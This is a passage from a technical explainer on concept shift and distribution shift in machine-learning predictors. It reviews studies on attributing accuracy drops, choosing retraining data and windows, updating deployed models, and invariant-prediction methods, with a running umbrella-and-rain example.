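\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)] ={}& \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]\big) \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X) - R_P(X)] \\
&+ \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is large if the new context has more of the inputs that the predictor already found hard. Giving those cases more weight in the old training data may then be enough. The middle line compares the two contexts on the same inputs, so it measures the effect of a changed P(Y|X). Correcting for that change requires new labels or an additional input variable. The last line is large if the predictor does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the remedy is to collect and label more of them.

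Several choices of S would work. Cai and colleagues use

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the old and new contexts. For the umbrella rule, S has umbrellas in 69% of photographs. On that mixture the rule errs 13% of the time if umbrellas have their ordinary meaning and 58% if they have their protest meaning. The three differences are about 7, 45 and 15 points.

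| Convention | Points from more umbrellas | Points from their changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days weighted to protest frequency | 11 | 56 |
| Protest days weighted to ordinary frequency | 47 | 20 |
| Shared distribution | 22 | 45 |

With many inputs, nobody can write down p and q, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which context each input came from. An old case gets more weight the more it looks like a new one, and vice versa. The weighted averages of the losses then estimate the two quantities that involve S. Cai and colleagues also show how to calculate confidence intervals for the results, and report that the overall conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice of S.

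They tested the method on predictors of whether a person had a job, using American census data from 2018. In one test they trained a predictor on West Virginia without education as an input, then applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). When they added education as an input and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

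In two other tests, Cai and colleagues changed the ages of the people in the training data. When the data included nobody over 25, most of the drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar inputs, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, more of the drop came from inputs that were familiar but hard, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Because the researchers built each shift themselves, these tests show that the method can recover a known cause, but they are weaker evidence that it can separate the causes of a shift nobody designed.

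### When the contexts share few inputs

The method compares P(Y|X) only for inputs that appear in both contexts. If the training data contain nobody over 25, there is no earlier relationship for 40-year-olds to compare with, so the method counts errors on them as errors on unfamiliar inputs. The less the two contexts overlap, the fewer cases there are for estimating the change in meaning, and the estimate leaves out any change outside the overlap.

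The intensive care records in Boston are an extreme example. After the switch to MetaVision, heart rate was recorded under a new item number for all patients. A classifier could therefore have told old records from new ones perfectly, and the two periods would have shared no inputs. An analyst who ran the method on the raw items could have concluded that the hospital needed labels for a new kind of patient, when it needed to match the old and new codes. Once both codes are mapped to heart rate, the periods overlap again.

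The result therefore depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. If a program's only input is whether umbrellas are up, then at a protest that input is familiar but has a new meaning. When the input is the whole photograph, it also includes the crowd and the police lines, and the same mistakes count as errors on unfamiliar inputs if the program was never trained on such scenes.

Cai and colleagues allow any description of a case to replace X, including the outcome itself. This helps with the wetter season, in which the umbrella rule's error rose from 6% to 7.5%. If an analyst divides that increase by reweighting the ordinary photographs, the extra umbrellas add 4 points and their changed meaning removes 2.5, because umbrellas became a more reliable sign of rain. Dividing the increase by outcome gives a simpler result. All 1.5 points come from the extra rain, because the rule still misses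 10% of rainy days and errs on 5% of dry ones.

### How common concept shift is

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct count. The researchers used five sets of tabular data (data in rows and columns). Three came from the American census, one covered road accidents and one covered taxi rides. They trained predictors in one place or year, tested them in others, and applied Cai and colleagues' method to the loss of a standard model built from decision trees. They also trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, to see whether accuracy in the old context predicted accuracy in the new one. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in new accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to old accuracy.

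| Prediction and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of an accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
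| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose these seven shifts to cover a wide range, and created the last one artificially because concept shift played a large part in nearly all the natural ones. They report that concept shift caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs of contexts where accuracy fell by more than eight points, and over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the proportion with mainly concept shift at 80%.

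They put the number of such pairs at 169. But 169 is the total number of pairs in their six natural settings (50 for each of three census tasks, 13 for accidents, and three each for taxis and later years), and 87.2% of 169 is not a whole number. The percentages probably describe a smaller group.

The pairs are also not independent. All but 16 of the 169 use census data, and the 50 pairs in each of the three large census groups share one training state. About one pair in six has a share between 50% and 60%, where another convention could move it across the cutoff. The count mostly reflects differences between places. Liu and colleagues found prominent differences in the inputs only when they compared years, and the New York example lost too little accuracy to pass the eight-point threshold. The finding is good evidence that signals often have a different meaning when a predictor is moved to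 another state, but weak evidence about how often their meaning changes over time in one place.

Later studies support this finding, although they share authors with the first. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version last revised in August 2025, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that concept shift is the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,650 pairs of states in three census tasks. On the insurance task, adjusting predictors with 32 labelled cases from the new state raised performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst concept shift. New labels should help most where old relationships have failed, so this result suggests that the method detects real concept shift. Namkoong's slides for a talk,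 *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, still present the dominance of concept shift in practice as an "initial conjecture".

### A different pattern in TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to disagree. TableShift contains 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes, in fields such as medicine, education and finance. Baseline models lost between 1.25 points of accuracy (predicting income in a new region) and 34.5 points (predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly). Across 19 kinds of model, accuracy before the shift and the amount of change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift.

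This is weaker evidence for label shift than it looks, because Gardner and colleagues use that term for any change in P(Y), whether or not P(X|Y) stays fixed, and they say that separating the kinds of shift was not their focus. A change in P(Y) nearly always changes P(Y|X) too, as in the wetter season, so the same data could show a large change in P(Y) in their analysis and a large concept shift in Liu and colleagues'. The methods Gardner and colleagues tried for handling a changed P(Y) also did not close the gap, which would be surprising if pure label shift were the only problem and the methods worked well.

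The 99% is also based on only 15 shifts, which Gardner and colleagues selected because accuracy changed. It cannot hold for every shift, because on protest days P(rain) stays at 0.2 and the umbrella rule's error still rises by 67 points.

The two groups also differ on whether the most accurate model before a shift is still the most accurate after it. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after a shift, whereas Liu and colleagues found a weak relationship wherever concept shift was large. Part of the difference may arise because Gardner and colleagues combined all 15 tasks, and a task that is easy before a shift will often be easy afterwards, whichever model is used. Liu and colleagues compared models on one shift at a time, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

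### Why images look different

Most work on distribution shift has used images, where Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the pixels contain nearly everything that determines the label, whereas a census table leaves out much of what determines a person's income. If the input reveals the context, a change in how common each context is cannot alter P(Y|X).

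The relationship between a classifier's features and the labels can change even if a person would label the full images the same way in both periods, because the classifier may use only part of each image. Cai and colleagues studied a land-use classifier trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that makes the features a network extracts look as similar as possible in both periods. DANN reduced the loss from unfamiliar features but increased the loss from a changed relationship between features and labels, and it was no more accurate on the later images.

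Average accuracy can hide these failures. Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes work that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in December 2025. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to a second, and searched the new data for cases on which the best models had become the worst. Such cases made up between 6% and 75% of the new data, depending on the dataset. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average accuracy there was high. A model might, for example, have learned to associate a disease with a marking that only the first hospital puts on its X-rays. Good average accuracy in a new hospital therefore does not rule out concept shift, although these percentages do not measure how common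 it is in images, because the researchers searched for reversals.

### Finding the people and the missing variable

Once analysts know that P(Y|X) has changed, they still need to find the inputs for which it changed. To look for these inputs, Liu and colleagues trained one model on each context, weighting both datasets towards the inputs the contexts share. They then fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. Each branch of the tree is a readable rule, so an analyst can see for which people the predictions differ most.

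They tried this on the income predictor, with 20,000 people from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. The tree picked out college-educated women over 30 who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. When they repeated the analysis with a neural network, it found a similar group but no particular occupations.

Liu and colleagues noticed that these jobs usually require a lot of communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The original inputs did not include language, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. The loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and all 22 algorithms improved. The same variable made no significant difference for a predictor moved from California to South Dakota.

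They also found that adding labelled data for 250 people from the group the tree had identified improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 people chosen at random. They describe the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis. The method needs labelled data from the new context, so it cannot give advance warning.

The result for English does not prove that language caused the shift. Incomes in Puerto Rico may be lower for many reasons. If people with limited English earn less in California, a model given data on English ability will lower its estimates for most Puerto Ricans and become more accurate, even if their English has little to do with their pay. Liu and colleagues say only that the missing variable "may be one cause".

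The split itself is even less informative about the cause. If people in a heat wave put up umbrellas for shade exactly as often as the protesters did against pepper spray, the analyst would get the same 11 and 56 points, although a heat wave and a protest movement end for different reasons and at different times. The labels may also be wrong. If a rain gauge breaks and records every day as dry, the umbrella rule's apparent error rises from 6% to 22%, and the method attributes the entire increase to a changed P(Y|X). Retraining on the new labels would then produce a predictor that never predicts rain. To find the broken gauge, someone has to compare its readings with another station's.

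## Updating a predictor after its context has changed

Once an analyst has confirmed that the labels are sound and that a signal's meaning has changed, someone has to choose training data for the next version of the predictor. There are usually plenty of old labels, but they describe a relationship that no longer holds, and there are few labels from the new context to show the current one.

Suppose people in a city switch to raincoats and open umbrellas only as a political symbol. Umbrellas still appear on 22% of days and it still rains on 20%, but the two are now unrelated, so the chance of rain given umbrellas has fallen from 0.82 to 0.20. The predictor's developers have 200 labelled days from before the change and 26 from after it. Umbrellas appeared on about 44 of the old days, and it rained on 36 of those. They appeared on about six of the new days, and it rained on one of those.

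Pooling all 226 days gives an estimate of about 0.75 for the chance of rain given umbrellas, which is far too high. The new days alone give the right answer on average, but with a large standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{5.7}} \approx 0.17$$

In this case the developers should discard the old days, since an error of 0.17 is much smaller than one of 0.55. A program that only has to choose between "rain" and "dry" needs even less precision. With six umbrella days from the new context, there is about a 90% chance that most of them would be dry and the program would learn the right answer. If it retrained every day on all the data so far, it would keep predicting rain from umbrellas for about 210 days after the change.

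But if the chance of rain given umbrellas had fallen only to 0.75, an estimate from the new days alone would typically be off by 0.18, and an estimate from all the days by only 0.08. How much history to keep depends on the size of the change, and six umbrella days are too few to measure the change well.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu et al., 2020), a review of more than 130 papers, recommends adjusting the existing predictor after a mild change and training a new one after a severe change. According to the review, few methods base their response on how severe the change is.

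### Windows and decay

The simplest compromise is a sliding window, in which the predictor learns only from the most recent cases. With a 60-day window, the estimate for umbrellas would fall below 0.5 about a month after people switched to raincoats, and the old data would be gone after 60 days. But the predictor would never have more than about 13 umbrella days to learn from, so its estimate would typically be wrong by about 0.1 even when nothing had changed. A 15-day window would correct the rule in about eight days but contain only about three umbrella days.

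Decay keeps all the data but gives older cases less weight. If the weight halves every 30 days, the estimate also falls below 0.5 after about a month. It is slightly less noisy than the estimate from the 60-day window, but the old cases influence it for longer. After 60 days they still have a quarter of the total weight, and the estimate is about 0.35.

Both methods require choosing a rate of forgetting before knowing when the next change will come. ADWIN avoids this by adjusting its window length to the data. Lu and colleagues describe another solution, Paired Learners, which runs a stable predictor alongside one that learns only from recent cases. If the stable predictor is often wrong where the recent one is right, the recent one replaces it.

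In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained several standard methods either on all past periods or only on the last one, then tested them on later periods of eight artificial datasets and ten small real ones. To show how much old data helps in practice, the table gives the average AUC for two methods that use decision trees and for a neural network.

| Data | Method | All periods | All periods, with dates as an input | Last period only |
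|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | CatBoost (trees) | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.684 |
| | LightGBM (trees) | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.662 |
| | Neural network | 0.621 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| Real | CatBoost (trees) | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.752 |
| | LightGBM (trees) | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.706 |
| | Neural network | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.648 |

Using only the last period worked better than pooling all periods without dates on the artificial data, where the shifts were stronger on average, but discarding the earlier periods made every method worse on the real data. These results fit the umbrella calculation, in which old data is worth keeping unless the change is large. They are averages, however, so a short history may still have been better for some of the real datasets.

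### Combining several predictors

An ensemble, a group of predictors that vote, can postpone the choice between old and new data. One member can learn from a long history and another from recent cases, with each member's vote weighted by how well it has performed lately.

In Dynamic Weighted Majority, one of the methods that Lu and colleagues review, a member of a group of predictors loses a fraction of its weight whenever it is wrong. If the whole group gets a case wrong, the method trains and adds a new member. The group can therefore adapt without anyone deciding on which day the context changed. Suppose each mistake halves a member's weight, and a group in the raincoat city contains the old umbrella rule, which errs on 33% of days, and a rule that always predicts dry weather, which errs on 20%. After 26 days, the umbrella rule will have made three or four more mistakes on average, which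 leaves it with about a tenth of the other rule's weight.

The weights still depend on labels, so late labels delay the response as they delay an alarm. Lu and colleagues also warn that the method can add new members too often, for example when the context changes gradually. A related method, Learn++.NSE, reduces this problem by weighting members according to their errors on the latest batch of cases.

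A change may also affect only some cases, as when the income predictor from California failed mainly for one group of people in Puerto Rico. Some decision-tree methods can then replace a single branch. They grow an alternative branch from recent data, compare it with the existing one and switch if the new branch does better. The rest of the tree still reflects the full history.

### Contexts that return

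Discarding the old predictor is a mistake if the old context comes back. A predictor refitted on protest days always predicts dry weather and is wrong on 20% of days in either context. That is sensible while the protests last, but once they end, the umbrella rule it replaced would be wrong on only 6% of days. The developers then have to gather new labels to relearn that rule.

In 1996, Widmer and Kubat designed FLORA3, an algorithm that can reuse old rules when an earlier context returns. Like their other FLORA algorithms, it describes a category with short rules learned from a window of recent examples, and it shortens the window when accuracy drops or the rules suddenly become more complicated. It also stores sets of rules that have been stable for some time. When it detects a possible change, it compares the stored sets with the examples in the window, updates the one that fits best and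 adopts it if it performs better than the current rules. The main tests used artificial categories that changed on a known schedule, so they show that the method can work but not how often real contexts return in the same form.

For a predictor with hundreds of inputs, choosing among a few stored predictors takes far fewer labels than training a new one. The difference is small when the only input is whether umbrellas are up, because a few days with umbrellas up are enough to relearn the rule.

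Ensembles can do the same thing if they keep members that are currently doing badly. Learn++.NSE can restore an old member's weight, whereas Dynamic Weighted Majority deletes any member whose weight falls too low. Storing more predictors has a drawback, because they must all be compared using the same few new labels. Lu and colleagues mention a method that limits the number of candidates by removing near-duplicates.

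### Corrections that keep the old meaning

Because new labels are scarce, several methods adapt a predictor using only unlabelled cases. Each relies on some part of the old relationship still holding, and fails if that part has changed.

Importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X) is the same as before. It trains on old labelled cases, but gives each one a weight of w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the old and new contexts. If P(Y|X) really is the same, the weighted average loss on old data equals the expected loss in the new context:

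$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

During a protest, the share of photographs with umbrellas rises from 22% to 91%. Reweighting the old photographs to match gives each one with umbrellas a weight of about 4.1 and each one without a weight of about 0.12. But the weights don't depend on whether it was raining, so 82% of the old photographs with umbrellas still show rain, and training on them produces the same rule. Reweighting helped in one of Cai and colleagues' tests, described earlier, because the only problem there was that the training data contained too many young people.

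Label-shift correction assumes that P(X|Y) is the same as before, and estimates the new P(Y) from the new inputs. A common version, which Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) mention in *DriftGuard*, uses the predictions of an existing classifier. For the umbrella rule, let π be the new chance of rain. If umbrellas still appear on 90% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones, the share of photographs with umbrellas must be

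$$0.9\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)$$

In the wetter season, umbrellas appeared in 47.5% of photographs. Solving for π gives 0.5, so the correction works. During the protest, the share was 91%, which gives π = 1.01. The chance of rain can't exceed 1, so a careful developer would at least notice that something is wrong. A program that rounded π down to 1 would predict rain every day and be wrong on 80% of days, which is even worse than the uncorrected rule.

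Neither correction would have any effect in the raincoat city. Umbrellas are as common as before, so all the importance weights are 1 and the estimated chance of rain stays at 0.2. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) lists concept shift as undetectable without labels from the new context. This is strictly true in the raincoat city, where the photographs look the same as before. During a protest, unlabelled photographs would show that something had changed, but not what umbrellas now meant.

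Test-time adaptation is a broader family of methods that adjust a predictor while it is in use. Some of them minimise the entropy of its predictions on new unlabelled cases. For a predicted probability *p*, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so minimising it makes the predictor more confident. This can help with photographs that have become blurrier, if the predictor is uncertain but still usually favours the right answer. But during a protest the umbrella predictor favours the wrong answer. Minimising entropy would push its estimate from 0.82 towards 1, while the true value is 0.21. If the estimate reached 0.95, the mean squared error on photographs with umbrellas would rise from 0.54 to 0.71. The calculation uses no labels, so it cannot correct the estimate.

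### Training on the past for use in the future

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) made the most systematic early comparison of methods for data that change over time, in *Wild-Time*. They assembled six prediction tasks, trained 13 methods on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The methods included ordinary training, which treats all the earlier years alike, and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from each period in turn, so the latest data have the most influence. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for deaths in hospital, where it gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

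| Task | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | Fine-tuning, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| News category from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
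| Research field from titles of preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

Every task became harder in later years. Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%, but the figures for ordinary training imply about 11.5 points, or 15% of the original performance. None of the other methods was consistently better than ordinary training. Extra influence for recent data helped with preprints, where the words associated with a field change over the years, but reduced accuracy on satellite images by ten points. (The difference for deaths in hospital is less certain, since the result of ordinary training varied by about nine points between runs.)

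No method in this comparison received labels from the later years, so the comparison tested how well the methods prepared for a change, not how well they recovered from one. Yao and colleagues also ran a version in which they updated the models at each period and tested them on the next few periods, and most of the conclusions were the same. They deliberately chose tasks that change gradually, so the results don't show how the methods would compare after a sudden change like a protest.

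Helli and colleagues tried to make a model learn how relationships change. They started from TabPFN, a neural network that takes a whole labelled dataset as input and predicts the outcomes of new cases in a single pass, without further training. It can do this because its developers trained it on millions of artificial datasets. Helli and colleagues trained their version, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, on datasets generated from causal models in which some relationships changed over time, so that it could learn to recognise a trend in past periods and extend it to the next one.

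Across all 18 test datasets, this approach reached an accuracy of 0.744 on later periods, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternative, and an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.786. Most of the gain came from the eight artificial datasets, which resemble the training data more closely than the real ones do. Accuracy rose from 0.665 to 0.754 on the artificial datasets and from 0.712 to 0.736 on the ten real ones. On the real datasets, the AUC hardly changed (0.820 to 0.822), but the predicted probabilities became more reliable, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 0.083 to 0.062.

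Nguyen and colleagues tested the method again on 14 datasets of their own, one of them in two versions. After the shift, the drift-resilient version of TabPFN was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard version. In the eight cases where standard TabPFN had lost a significant amount of accuracy, the drift-resilient version was on average 2.2 points less accurate, and none of those losses became small enough to count as harmless. It improved accuracy in two of the eight. In one of these, where the data moved from forests at 2,000–2,500 metres to forests above 3,000 metres, accuracy rose only from 7% to 11%. On another dataset, which moved from photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy fell from 72% to 64%.

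The two results do not contradict each other, because most datasets in the second set involve shifts the method was not built to handle. A move from one hospital to another, or from photographs to sketches, provides no series of past periods from which to infer a trend. Only one of the 14 datasets splits the data by date, at the financial crisis of September 2008, and there the two versions of TabPFN were almost equally accurate. Nguyen and colleagues were also proposing a method for detecting harmful shifts, and used the result to argue that adaptation cannot replace detection. Their test is good evidence that the adaptation method offers no general protection against distribution shift. It provides little evidence about gradual trends, for which the best evidence is still the small gain on Helli and colleagues' real datasets.

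### When to retrain, and on which cases

If new labels do arrive, the developers still have to decide when to act on them. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), developers commonly retrain every night or every month, partly because there is little evidence about when a more elaborate policy does better. The paper also points out that the old model keeps making predictions while developers prepare a new one, a delay that research on drift often ignores. If it took two weeks to replace the umbrella rule in the raincoat city, the rule would make almost five mistakes in that time. Always predicting dry weather would produce about three, so a crude temporary substitute can be worthwhile.

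A predictor can also be updated without a full retrain. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes four policies for a model trained on loans issued before 2010 to predict loan outcomes. The first policy never updates the model. In each period, the second recalibrates the model, the third retrains it on the previous three years of data, and the fourth chooses between these actions based on the measured drift and reliability. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and uses labels from the previous period to learn a curve that converts the model's scores into new probabilities.

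Recalibration needs fewer labels than retraining because it has only one curve to estimate. It would be enough for the umbrella rule, since it could lower the score of 0.82 to 0.20. But the curve in this study can only rise or stay level, so it can't change the order in which the model ranks borrowers. If missed payments used to indicate risk and no longer do, the model will rank many reliable borrowers below risky ones, and only retraining can fix that.

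A system can also learn from experience when to retrain. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) assigns each decision to retrain a reward or penalty once the labels arrive. The paper reports that a cautious policy of this kind did better than common rules of thumb, including a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. Matching the number of updates is important because a policy could otherwise do better just by retraining more often.

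DriftGuard, Xin and colleagues' system for moderating online comments, determines both when to retrain its model and which comments to use. It monitors the overall wording of comments, attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, how much toxic content the model predicts and how much it misses. If any of these rises above a threshold, the system updates the model on 800 labelled comments. Most are toxic comments that the model is likely to miss, and the rest include harmless comments that it tends to flag and comments it is uncertain about.

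Xin and colleagues tested this on two shifts. In the first, a model trained on earlier news comments classified comments from 2017. In the second, a model trained on one collection of toxic comments classified DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. They compared DriftGuard with not updating the model and with updating it on 800 random comments, half of them toxic. Recall is the share of toxic comments the model caught.

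| Test | Update | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from 2017 | None | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| | Random cases | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| | DriftGuard's selection | 87.8% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| | Random cases | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| | DriftGuard's selection | 85.2% | 60.1% |

The large gain on DynaHate is less impressive than it looks. A classifier flags a comment when its score passes a cut-off, and Xin and colleagues chose cut-offs to catch 85% of toxic comments where possible. They set the original model's cut-off on old data, but the updated models' cut-offs on data from the new context. The updated model's recall of 85.2% is therefore close to the target, and changing only the original model's cut-off might have achieved much of the gain, though the study did not test this. The reported error rates also imply that about 55% of the DynaHate comments were toxic, so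 flagging every comment would have caught all the toxic ones with an accuracy of 55%.

The comparison with random cases is fairer because both updated models had their cut-offs set in the same way. It suggests that choosing cases adds about three points of recall and one or two points of accuracy. Xin and colleagues report that random selection left fewer toxic comments undetected as a share of all comments, but the reported share does not match its recall. About half of the 2017 comments were toxic, so with a recall of 85.0%, the missed toxic comments should make up about 7.5% of all comments, but the paper gives 5.0%.

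DriftGuard also needs labels for more than the 800 comments, because it has to know which comments are toxic before it can select the toxic ones that the model misses. Xin and colleagues already had labels for everything, but a real moderation team would have to label many more than 800 comments or use a rough substitute for labels. The paper leaves the problems of delayed labels and the cost of human review to later work.

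### Changing a predictor that people already rely on

A new predictor can make fewer mistakes overall and still make some that the old one didn't. In the raincoat city, replacing the umbrella rule with one that always predicts dry weather lowers the error from 33% to 20%. But on 4.4% of all days, umbrellas are up and it rains, so the old rule is right and the new one is wrong. Someone who has learned when to trust the old predictor will be misled by these new mistakes.

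Retraining can also reproduce a fault in the new data, as it would with a broken rain gauge, or keep changing the outcome being predicted, as in the bank's case. Developers therefore usually test a new version before they release it. A test on the 200 old days would favour the old rule, which would have an error of 6% on them, compared with 20% for the new one. The test has to use labelled cases from the new context that were not used in the retraining, which leaves even fewer to learn from. Developers can get more evidence by running the new version alongside the old one for a while without acting on its predictions. Only the days on which the two disagree can show which is better, and in the raincoat city there are six or seven of these a month.

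Keeping the old version makes it possible to roll back if the new one fails. Rolling back may also be right when the old context returns, such as when a protest ends. But it can't restore the old context. When the hospital in Boston replaced its record system, its old item numbers disappeared, and returning to an older model would not have restored them. If neither version works, a simple rule or a human decision may be the safer fallback.

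US law also limits updates to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The August 2025 version of the agency's guidance for devices that use AI recommends that a plan describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. Changes that follow an authorised plan do not need another submission, but they must keep the device within its intended use.

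Such a plan suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, like yearly retraining on recent patients or adding a new type of scanner. The manufacturer must also decide what counts as an acceptable result before seeing how the new model performs. A pandemic is harder to plan for. A manufacturer of sepsis software could have had permission in 2019 to retrain on new patients, but counting viral sepsis as a correct alert would have changed what the software predicts, and might well have needed a new review.

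## Relying on signals expected to keep their meaning

Developers start updating a predictor only after it has begun to fail. They can also try to prevent the failure by using only signals whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment.

Umbrellas are an effect of rain, whereas low air pressure helps cause it. A protest affects neither the pressure nor the weather that follows from it. Suppose pressure is low on 25% of days, and it rains on 60% of those days and about 7% of the others, for the usual total of 20%. A rule that predicts rain whenever pressure is low is wrong on 15% of days: 10% are dry despite low pressure, and 5% are rainy without it. On ordinary days this is much worse than the umbrella rule's 6%. During a protest, the pressure rule is still wrong on 15% of days, while the umbrella rule is wrong on 73%.

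Causes are not always safe to rely on. Moving the barometer to a hilltop lowers its readings in the same weather. Other signals can be stable without being causes. Wet pavement is an effect of rain, but protests do not affect it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but one predicts the other fairly well.

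### Testing every set of signals

Developers often don't know which signals are causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen propose a way to find out from data gathered in several environments. If a set of signals contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the chance of the outcome given those signals should be the same in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself.

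Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes every possible set of signals S, including the empty set, and tests whether P(Y|S) is the same in all environments. It rejects a set if the differences are larger than chance would explain. It then keeps only the signals that all the remaining sets have in common:

$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S\ \text{not rejected}} S$$

One version of the test fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same average and spread in each environment.

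Suppose the developers have data from ordinary days and from a stormy month of protests, when pressure was low on 60% of days. The table compares one probability for each set of signals.

| Signals in the set | Probability compared | Ordinary days | Stormy month of protests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rain | 0.20 | 0.39 | Rejected |
| Pressure | Rain given low pressure | 0.60 | 0.60 | Accepted |
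| Umbrellas | Rain given umbrellas | 0.82 | 0.40 | Rejected |
| Both | Rain given low pressure and umbrellas | 0.96 | 0.61 | Rejected |

Only pressure passes, so the method keeps it. This result depends on the storms as well as the protests. If the protests had come in ordinary weather, the chance of rain would have been 0.20 in both environments, and the empty set would have passed along with the set containing pressure. These two sets share no signals, so the method would have selected nothing.

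The method is cautious by design. Let S* be the true set of direct causes, and let α be the probability that the test wrongly rejects a stable set. The test then accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the signals common to all accepted sets must belong to S*, so

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

When there is too little data or the environments are too similar, the method accepts more sets and keeps fewer signals. This protects the developers from falsely claiming that a signal is a cause, but it may leave them with no signals to predict from.

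In the main version of the method, the guarantee assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. The environments also can't depend on the outcome, so developers could divide their days by season but not by whether the streets had flooded. The number of sets is a practical problem, since ten signals give 1,024 sets and thirty give more than a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest using ordinary regression to shorten the list of signals first.

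*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) praises the idea but points out that analysts can seldom use the data at hand to confirm the causes a method identifies.

### A penalty for relationships that vary

Testing sets of signals doesn't work for photographs, because individual pixels aren't meaningful causes. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues instead train a model to construct stable features from the raw input. In their motivating example, a classifier learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Developers usually shuffle the two collections together, which removes this evidence.

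Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for the representation with the lowest total loss for which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

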